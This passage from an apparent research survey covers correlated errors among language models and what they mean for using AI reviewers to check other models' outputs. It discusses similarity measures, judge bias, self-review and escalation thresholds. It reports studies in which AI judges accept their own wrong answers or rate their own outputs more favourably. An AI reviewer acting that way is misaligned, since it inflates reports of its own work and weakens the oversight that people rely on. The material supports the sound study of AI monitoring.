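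Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to systems built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance in the calculation above then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If a different 20% of items are hard for the reviewer in the example, both systems fail on only 1.75% of items and s drops below 9%. Deliberate diversity therefore helps when it changes which items are hard. A second system from another developer adds much less if the same items are hard for it.

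Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a screen of 200 test cases. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

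Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. Trios would have averaged less than one failure per million cases if the programs had failed independently, but correlated failures limited the reduction to about two-thirds. A single reviewer can't form a majority against the producer, but it could flag any case where their outputs differ.

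Changing the form of the task can also make models less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has models translate a programming task into formal specifications in two deliberately different languages. Using two languages instead of one reduced the rate at which wrong specifications matched each other from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. Some of the remaining matches probably come from misreading the task itself, which changing the language doesn't correct.

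### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Error correlation doesn't reflect which wrong answer each model gives. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. They did this for every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from HuggingFace, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

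When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on HELM. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%, respectively. On questions like HELM's, comparing an average pair's answers would miss about 60% of the cases where both models are wrong.

More accurate pairs matched more often. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy have a predicted match rate of about 74%, compared with 60% for an average pair. A shared developer adds only 2 percentage points. But on HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds only 5 points, while a shared developer adds about 7 and a shared architecture about 8.

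Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Someone who used one to check the other because they came from different companies would have caught almost none of these errors by comparing answers.

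Kim and colleagues also had the best model from each developer judge other models, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. This is the same as accepting an output whenever the reviewer would have given it. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because some of their wrong answers matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The overrating was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

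The trend with accuracy is hard to interpret, partly because better models fail on different questions from weaker ones. If the questions they still miss tend to have one especially tempting wrong option, their answers will match more often even if the models haven't become more alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that raw agreement depends on how strongly a question's wrong options attract models in general. The reviewer will miss about the same errors on those questions whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether a more unusual model would help.

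### Similar models as judges and teachers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity, called CAPA, that adjusts for accuracy and also distinguishes between different wrong answers:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with these accuracies would pick the same option if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

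Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right, and are both wrong on 12% of the questions, have a ρ of 0.5. If each puts all its probability on one option and their wrong answers match on 70% of the questions both miss, CAPA is 0.43. If their wrong answers never match, CAPA falls to 0.19, but ρ is still 0.5.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models it marked averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy,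 the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A reviewer with this bias will miss more errors from models that resemble it. The study is correlational, however, and Goel and colleagues note that showing causation would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

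In their second experiment, Goel and colleagues studied *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a larger model is trained on a smaller model's answers and can end up better than its teacher. They used four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before training to 82.5% afterwards, compared with 79.2% for the teachers. Students gained more when they were less similar to their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student.

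To find out where the gains came from, the researchers also trained students on the true answers. The weak teacher got some test items right that these students still got wrong. Students taught by the weak teacher scored 42% on those items, so they had learned some things from it that training on the true answers did not teach. A student can learn less in this way from a teacher that makes the same mistakes.

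Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard, measuring each model's similarity to models of comparable accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test sets. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't appear to be the main cause. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make models less similar.

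### Evidence from frontier models

Those leaderboards mostly predate the current generation of models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that choose the better of two responses. With only two options, models that fail on the same item make the same wrong choice. The table gives average accuracy and average error correlation on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a general test of judges, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns safety.

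| Judges | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench ρ | PKU-SafeRLHF accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the three judges from different developers made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two models that each err on 8% of items, a ρ of 0.56 gives an s of about 60%. Two of the small open models err far more often but have a ρ of 0.20, so their s would be about 47%. The stronger models make far fewer errors but would have more trouble catching each other's.

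Among the six frontier judges, pairs from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between the Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small model's error rate makes it a worse reviewer than that low correlation suggests.

Suppose a frontier judge errs on 11% of items, and a system flags its choice whenever a second judge chooses differently. With a small open model as the second judge, the system would catch about 57% of the errors and flag 33% of the correct choices. With an equally accurate frontier judge from another developer, it would catch 52% of the errors and flag only 6% of the correct choices. The small model's errors have a low correlation with the first judge's, which slightly raises the catch rate, but using the small model also produces more than five times as many false alarms.

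Hossain and colleagues looked for the cause of the high correlations. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each item barely changed them on RewardBench, though different items may be hard for a frontier model. Training three small models by reinforcement learning to make better judgements lowered their error correlation slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment does not show why the frontier judges fail together.

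Mistakes in the answer key could be part of the reason. Suppose two models each err independently on 5% of items, but the key is wrong on 3% of them. When both models give the right answer to a wrongly keyed item, the test records two errors. The measured error rate would be 7.7% and the measured ρ about 0.33, even though the models' real errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected ρ for their open models. Those models made so many real errors that a few false ones mattered little. Judges that are 92% accurate make fewer real errors, so false ones matter more.

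Different models do make the same mistakes in practice. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. In some cases where every model chose the same "wrong" answer, the test itself was at fault, but faulty questions don't explain all shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer key, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

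#### Forecasting

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already resolved. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

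The 0.77 can't be used as ρ in the formula for joint errors, because each model's error is calculated from the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. If two forecasters gave random, unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions where half the outcomes were "yes", their errors would correlate at 0.86. The same problem affects a third dataset in Kim and colleagues' study, in which models rated how well résumés fitted jobs and the researchers subtracted the same human rating from every model's score.

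All three forecasting models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake. A reviewer model with the same bias as the model that made the forecast would tend to rate an inflated forecast as reasonable.

### When agreement is good evidence

Even so, agreement between models can be strong evidence that an answer is right. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that err for unrelated reasons will rarely give the same wrong answer. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the models agree on 724 items, and 640 of those answers, or 88%, are right. That share would be 100% if their wrong answers never matched, and 84% if they matched whenever both models were wrong.

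In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested using agreement between models to choose among answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Qwen and three models from other families (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then formed a panel. Each member solved the problem once without seeing those solutions, and the system picked the solution whose final answer the most panel members had reached. Liu compared this method with four *reward models*, which developers train specifically to score solutions.

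On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the panel's choices were right 96.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for the reward models. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the panel scored 35.9% and the reward models between 26.8% and 32.3%. The panel's lead over the best reward model was not statistically significant on either test, but the panel beat the other three on both and needed no labelled training data. When a model scored the candidate solutions itself, it did worse than the panel, with 93.2% on MATH-500 and 26.3% on GPQA.

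Liu also measured how strongly errors correlated within different kinds of panel. The average ρ was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the reduction therefore came from using different models, and using different families added a little more. Even at 0.47, the errors were far from independent, so the panel succeeded largely because its models gave different wrong answers.

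Liu predicts how a panel will do by assuming that questions vary in difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, and that models are drawn to a tempting wrong answer. Let m be the probability that a model that errs gives this answer. For two equally accurate models, the chance that both give it is m² times the joint error rate from the formula above. With an error rate of 20%, a ρ of 0.5 and an m of 0.8, this chance is 7.7%. With four models it falls to 2.9%, but it would be less than 0.1% if their errors were independent.

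The results differ widely between subjects. The table shows how often all four models agreed on a wrong answer, and how often they were right when they all agreed.

| Benchmark | Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.3% | 70.2% |

On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of the problems, so a system could accept most answers with very few errors. The figures for GPQA imply that the panel was unanimous on only about 13% of the questions and wrong on almost a quarter of those. Liu describes unanimous errors as near zero on mathematics, but they occurred on 4.0% of all problems in OlympiadBench, a harder mathematics set, which is a larger share than on GPQA.

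Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models agreed and were marked wrong. In two, the marking was wrong. In the other four, the models had followed the same convention or made the same assumption, such as giving an energy per mole where the key had it per gram. The panel got 37% of the GPQA questions right, which is surprisingly low for models of this strength, so format or marking problems may have affected more questions than those two.

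Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is right only if their wrong answers tend to differ and there is a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same. Liu compared programs by running them on the same inputs and checking whether their outputs matched. Programs passed held-out tests 95% of the time when the whole panel's programs behaved alike, compared with 53% when the panel split. The panel doesn't need an answer key, but predicting how often it will be unanimously wrong requires a few hundred questions with known answers, preferably from the same kind of work.

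The models must also answer before they see each other's work. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of AI agents the Wason task, in which they choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Every agent in the main experiment ran on the same model, and each started from the answer of a participant in an earlier human study. When the model ran in reasoning mode and ordinary words replaced the task's familiar letters and numbers, nearly 99% of the groups agreed unanimously after discussion, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, on the original task, 87% of groups agreed unanimously when agents could read each other's messages, compared with 31% when they couldn't.

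Agents that share one model are an extreme case, but the experiment shows that agreement after discussion can come from the models influencing each other as much as from evidence about the answer.

The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident when they give the most common answer, even on questions where that answer is wrong. On such questions, trusting the more confident of two people tends to favour the common mistake. Two models that have learned from similar text have the same problem with popular falsehoods.

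## Choosing the reviewer: the same model, a relative or a stranger

A reviewer that gives the same wrong answers as the producer will miss most of those errors. The usual advice is to make the reviewer "independent", which can mean three different changes: running the review in a new conversation that leaves out the exchange in which the producer wrote the output, using a different model, or using a more capable one. Someone who copies code from one chatbot into a different, stronger one makes all three changes at once, so if the review finds a bug, they can't tell which change exposed it.

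A new conversation should change only how readily the reviewer flags the producer's errors. It can't lower s, the share of those errors that the reviewer would also make, because the model's knowledge stays the same. A different model of equal ability should lower s if it fails on different items. A more able model usually lowers s by making fewer errors, even if it comes from the same family as the producer.

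### How much a review improves accuracy

Lu and colleagues compare reviewers by their verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the producer's accuracy. This equals the producer's error rate minus the residual error. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the gain is 8.7 percentage points.

The measure is designed for systems that discard a rejected answer and have the producer try again. In 144 pairings of smaller models, it predicted the actual improvement in accuracy, and its predictions were better when the producer had up to ten attempts than when it had three. It is treated as an upper bound on the improvement, because trying again can't correct a mistake that the producer makes on every attempt.

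The gain can never exceed the producer's error rate, so it is a poor way to compare reviewers that worked with different producers. For example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a gain of 16.2 points if the producer errs half the time, 8.7 if it errs 20% of the time, and 2.4 if it errs 5% of the time.

### Reviewing itself, its relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, matrix multiplication, logic puzzles, common sense, science and social science. Most of their results come from 21 post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each acting as both producer and reviewer. The reviewer saw the problem and the answer, reasoned in writing, and gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" rather than a confidence score.

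Self-review gave the smallest gains, review within a family gave somewhat larger ones, and review across families gave the largest. Models that solved the problems better were also more accurate reviewers overall. But they accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their relatives, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

Part of the pattern in the gains comes from how many errors the producer makes. A strong model reviewing its own output has few errors to remove, whereas its gain from reviewing other families is averaged over all their models, including very small ones that make many errors.

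The share of wrong answers a reviewer accepts doesn't have this problem, but it depends on s, the share of the producer's errors that the reviewer would also make. In self-review, nearly all errors are shared, except slips that the model wouldn't repeat on a second attempt, so the catch rate is close to u, the rate at which the reviewer flags shared errors. With a different producer, the catch rate is a mixture of u and k, the higher rate at which the reviewer flags errors on items it would have got right. A reviewer with k = 0.9 and u = 0.3 would miss 70% of its own errors but only 46% of the errors of a producer with s = 0.6, even if it had no bias towards its own work.

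Some of the families are also related. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on output from its R1 model. Of the four families in the main analysis, only Llama comes from outside the Qwen line, so some of the "cross-family" reviews paired related models. A reviewer from an unrelated family might do better than these averages show.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, using a text-embedding model to compare the wording and content of different models' solutions. Across 108 cross-family pairings, reviewers accepted more wrong answers from producers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. A second measure, based on the probability the reviewer assigned to the producer's text (as in cross-model perplexity), showed the same pattern. However, accurate models tend to write similar solutions because they reach the same right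 answers, so a producer that resembles the reviewer may also make fewer errors, and errors that are harder to catch.

### Models that already check their work

Post-training raised the problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and that of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. Both families also became better at reviewing other families' answers, but they gained less from reviewing their own and accepted more of their own wrong answers. The improvement in reviewing other families' answers is the clearer result because the producers stayed almost the same. In self-review, the training changed both the producer and the reviewer, and a model that makes far fewer errors has less to gain from review.

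Another reason, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from a separate self-review.

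That fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only four families, and a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. A stronger test would be to stop a reasoning model from checking its work as it goes and see whether a separate review then becomes useful.

### When checking is easier than solving

Filling in a Sudoku grid takes work, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. A reviewer can catch a wrong grid even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle, so u can be high. You can rarely check the answer to a factual question this way. A reviewer that doesn't know when a treaty was signed usually can't tell whether a proposed date is right.

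The results broadly follow this distinction. Reviewing helped more on Sudoku, on school and competition mathematics, and on 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The largest 3SAT puzzles tested had eight variables, which gives 256 combinations to search, but checking a proposed combination only requires reading each clause once. Reviewing helped less on common sense, general knowledge and graduate-level science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, where the obvious check is to do the calculation again.

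A reviewer can often check a mathematics answer by substituting it into the problem's conditions or redoing one suspicious step, though not every problem allows such a shortcut. The result for competition mathematics is less certain than the others because the problems came from past AIME exams, and Lu and colleagues think some models may have been trained on similar ones.

In the example of 1,000 outputs, doubling u from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the gain from 8.7 points to 12.8. An easy check can therefore make up for much, but not all, missing knowledge. Reviews by other models produced larger gains on tasks where models were more accurate, even though there were fewer errors to remove. A reviewer apparently needs some competence at a task to check work on it. Self-review produced little gain on any of the tasks.

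### Two reviews of the same document

Song's experiment with planted errors comes closer to separating the effect of a new conversation from the effect of a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 documents, all in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. Song tested ten ways of reviewing them and ran each way three times per document, for a total of 900 sessions.

The table shows six of these methods. In all six, the review request contained the document but not the original task. F1 is a combined score that is high only if a reviewer finds many of the errors and most of its complaints are justified.

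| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Complaints that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, original conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second review in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

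Starting a new conversation did not help Claude find more errors. It did raise the share of Claude's complaints that matched a planted error, but the difference in F1 was not statistically significant. Asking for a second review in the same conversation made the results worse, and was the only method that differed significantly from a new conversation.

Using a different model as the reviewer did not always improve results either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight outside model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, and its F1 fell to 24.0% when its input also included the original task. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its F1 was not significantly higher than Claude's.

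The clearest advantage came from combining reviews. The mixed pair described earlier (Claude in a new conversation plus GPT-5.4) found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 6.7 to 22 percentage points). But on the 29 documents with complete records, the mixed pair found 56.6% and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding errors than Claude. Adding a third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total only to 58.0%.

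Some evidence suggests that different models tend to find different errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. An outside model also has gaps in its own knowledge. Of the 1,995 complaints from outside reviewers that matched no planted error, 136 were that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because it was missing from the reviewing model's training data.

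Reviewers also labelled each complaint by severity, but the label was a weak guide to whether the complaint was justified. Outside reviewers rated 70% of their matching complaints as major or critical, and 55% of their other complaints.

These results need more caution than the number of sessions suggests. Song is the only author, and the earlier preprints that supplied the documents and the same-model reviews were not peer reviewed. Nobody audited the automatic matching by hand, and a complaint with the right line number could count as a match even if it described a different problem. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its complaints appeared word for word in the script that created the files, and the remaining records are unverified.

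The 56.7% figure also came from one of the better pairings. In other combinations of the same runs, a mixed pair found as little as 44.7%, and two reviews by Claude found as little as 30.0%. Song then ran a similar comparison on public data from another benchmark, where replacing one same-model review with one from a different model made no detectable difference.

Another limit of the experiment is that Claude planted the errors, according to Song's logs, so they were errors it could recognise. In ordinary work, a model also makes mistakes because it has learned something false, and same-model review is most likely to miss those. The experiment may therefore understate the value of an outside reviewer.

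### Do models favour their own work?

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and others reported that language models prefer their own summaries to those of other models, and that the preference is stronger in models that better recognise their own writing. But a model may rate its own work highly because the work is good. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing scores can show a false bias if the other models' outputs are worse. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to correct for this by subtracting an outside estimate of quality from the judge's score.

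It is easier to tell whether a model is right to prefer its own answers when the questions have known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. On questions from the mathematics test MATH-500 where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

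This apparent favouritism may arise because a judge that got a question wrong also finds other wrong answers to it convincing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose that answer, authorship isn't the cause. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

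The remaining 10.4% is an average over very different judges. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on MMLU:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The excess grows with model size, and for the largest model it makes up almost a third of the original preference. Limiting the control to wrong answers equivalent to the judge's own gave similar but noisier results. But on the news summaries from the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. Only some models seem to have a real self-preference, so a team would have to test its own reviewer.

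These experiments asked judges to choose between two answers, while a reviewer usually has to accept or reject one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied a task closer to review. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether outputs met criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. For each judge, the researchers divided the rate at which it wrongly accepted its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly accepted those of unrelated models.

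On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, which was not significantly different from 1. A ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 accepted at most 5% of the unrelated models' failures, because it can't have accepted more than 100% of its own.

Pombal and colleagues argue that difficulty doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5's ratio remained high in most groups of items that the 12 judges found about equally hard to assess. But average difficulty across judges doesn't show which problems are hard for GPT-5 in particular. By definition, GPT-5 failed on every item in the first rate, and it could probably have solved many of those in the second. Suppose an impartial reviewer has k = 0.99 and u = 0.3 and shares only 3% of the other models' errors.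 It would miss 70% of its own errors and about 3% of the other models' errors, a ratio of about 23.

GPT-5 looks like a poor reviewer of its own code in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the reviewer responds to signs of its own authorship, rewriting the output in a different style might help. If it repeats its own misunderstanding, the system needs a reviewer with different knowledge. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio on the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it.

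Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce the reviewer's bias. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced the preference for wrong answers. But with the control that Roytburg and colleagues added, the effect was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

### When the reviewer sees where the answer came from

A model can also treat the same text differently depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected an error in their own output with how well they corrected the identical error in text from outside. It reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, a measure of how much worse they did with their own output. Adding a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could correct many of these errors when prompted to look. The tested models were not reasoning models, which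 often write such words unprompted.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in ratings. Models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song proposed that a new conversation removes this blind spot because the output then arrives as outside text. The later results give the idea little support, since Claude found no more errors in a new conversation than in the original one. But they aren't a strong test, because Claude had planted the errors in separate sessions, so even in the original conversation it was not reviewing mistakes it had made there.

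A reviewer in a new conversation can still be misled by a bad framing of the problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that got all 42 of its test cases right but failed in use, because the model it was checking had divided the problem into the wrong parts. The verifier checked those parts and never saw the final answer. To avoid this, a reviewer needs the original task as well as the output.

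On the other hand, seeing the original task may narrow what a reviewer looks for. When Song withheld it, F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance. But without the task, a reviewer can't tell when a well-written program solves the wrong problem.

None of these experiments compares how a reviewer judges the same answer with and without the producer's reasoning. The reasoning might help the reviewer find a faulty step, or it might lead the reviewer to the same wrong conclusion. In Shao's experiment, agents in a group agreed much more often, including on wrong answers, when they read each other's messages.

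### Separating the causes

Song calls for an experiment that varies the producer, the reviewer and the conversation independently. Each model would act as both producer and reviewer, and all the reviewers would judge the same outputs. The errors should come from the producers' ordinary work. Each reviewer would first answer every question alone, so that the researchers could measure the catch rate separately for shared errors and errors the reviewer would have avoided.

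| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The same model reviews an output in the original conversation and in a new one | The conversation |
| The same model reviews an output under different authors' names | The stated author |
| Two equally accurate reviewers, one from the producer's family and one from another | The family |
| Two reviewers from one family with different accuracy | Ability |
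| A reviewer judges its own wrong answer and another model's equivalent wrong answer | Preference for its own work |
| A reviewer sees an answer with and without the producer's reasoning | Influence of the reasoning |

The comparison of model families is the hardest to arrange, because two models with the same average accuracy can still differ on individual subjects, so researchers would have to match them by subject. They would also have to give every set-up the same amount of computation, since two reviews usually find more errors than one.

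Such an experiment needs many errors. Each reviewer would need a separate set of about 375 to give an 80% chance of distinguishing catch rates of 54% and 64% at the 5% significance level. If the producer is wrong 20% of the time, each set would require about 1,900 outputs. Fewer would be enough if both reviewers judged the same errors. The MMLU result for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the clearer signs of genuine self-preference, is based on 50 errors.

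## How much self-monitoring is enough

Anyone who has measured how a reviewer performs on a producer's errors can calculate whether the reviewer's flags alone keep residual error under a chosen limit. The calculation uses s (the share of the producer's errors that the reviewer would also make), u (the rate at which the reviewer flags those shared errors) and k (the rate at which it flags the rest).

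### The catch rate for a 5% limit

Suppose again that 200 of the producer's 1,000 outputs are wrong, k is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 10%. This time the user tolerates a residual error of at most 5%. The reviewer accepts 720 of the 800 correct outputs. If it also accepts m wrong ones, residual error is m / (720 + m), which reaches 5% when

m = 0.05 × 720 / 0.95 ≈ 38.

The reviewer can miss about 38 errors and must catch the other 162, a catch rate of 81%.

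If s is 0.6, the reviewer would have avoided 80 of the errors, and it catches 72 of them. It must also catch 90 of the 120 shared errors, so u must be about 75%. If s is 0.2, the reviewer catches 144 of the 160 errors it would have avoided and needs to catch only 18 of the 40 shared ones, so u must be about 45%. In the original example, u was 30%, which is too low in both cases.

In general, for a producer with error rate e, a reviewer with false-alarm rate f and a limit r,

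required catch rate = 1 − r(1 − e)(1 − f) / [e(1 − r)],

required u = [required catch rate − (1 − s)k] / s.

Each row below changes one quantity and keeps the others as they were, with s at 0.6 unless the row changes it.

| Change | Required catch rate | Required u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 75% |
| s falls from 0.6 to 0.2 | 81% | 45% |
| k rises from 0.9 to 1 | 81% | 68% |
| False-alarm rate rises from 10% to 20% | 83% | 79% |
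| Producer's error rate falls from 20% to 10% | 57% | 36% |
| Limit rises from 5% to 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Limit falls from 5% to 2% | 93% | 94% |

A better producer makes the reviewer's job much easier, unless the reviewer shares the producer's remaining errors. If s rose to 0.9 as the error rate fell to 10%, u would have to be 54% instead of 36%. Extra false alarms make the limit harder to meet because they remove correct outputs from the accepted pool while the missed errors stay in it. No value of u would meet a limit of 1%, since the 8 errors the reviewer misses on items it understands already make up 1.1% of what it accepts.

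Even a perfect reviewer has to flag some outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share as (e − r)/(1 − r), where e is the model's error rate and r is the highest error rate allowed among the outputs that aren't flagged. In the example, the minimum is 15.8%, so a perfect reviewer would flag 158 of the 1,000 outputs, all of them wrong. The reviewer in the example would flag about 242. Kotte also calculated the minimum for five open models with r set to 10%. It was 26% on humanities questions from MMLU and 78% on a set of open factual questions, where the models were wrong 80% of the time.

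### When a case is worth escalating

A limit on residual error applies to all the accepted outputs together. To decide about a single output, a system can compare costs, an approach that goes back to C. K. Chow's work on classifiers in 1970. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, M the cost of letting a wrong output through and R the cost of having a person check it. Accepting the output costs pM on average. Escalating it costs R, if the person always finds the error. The system should therefore escalate when

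pM > R, or p > R/M.

If a missed error counts as a loss of 50 and a check by a person as a loss of 5, a check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the person finds only 80% of errors, a check prevents less damage on average, so the threshold rises to 12.5%.

Suppose the 1,000 outputs fall into three groups.

| Chance of error | Outputs | Errors | Cost of accepting the group | Cost of escalating the group |
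|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 11% | 200 | 22 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 83% | 200 | 166 | 8,300 | 1,000 |

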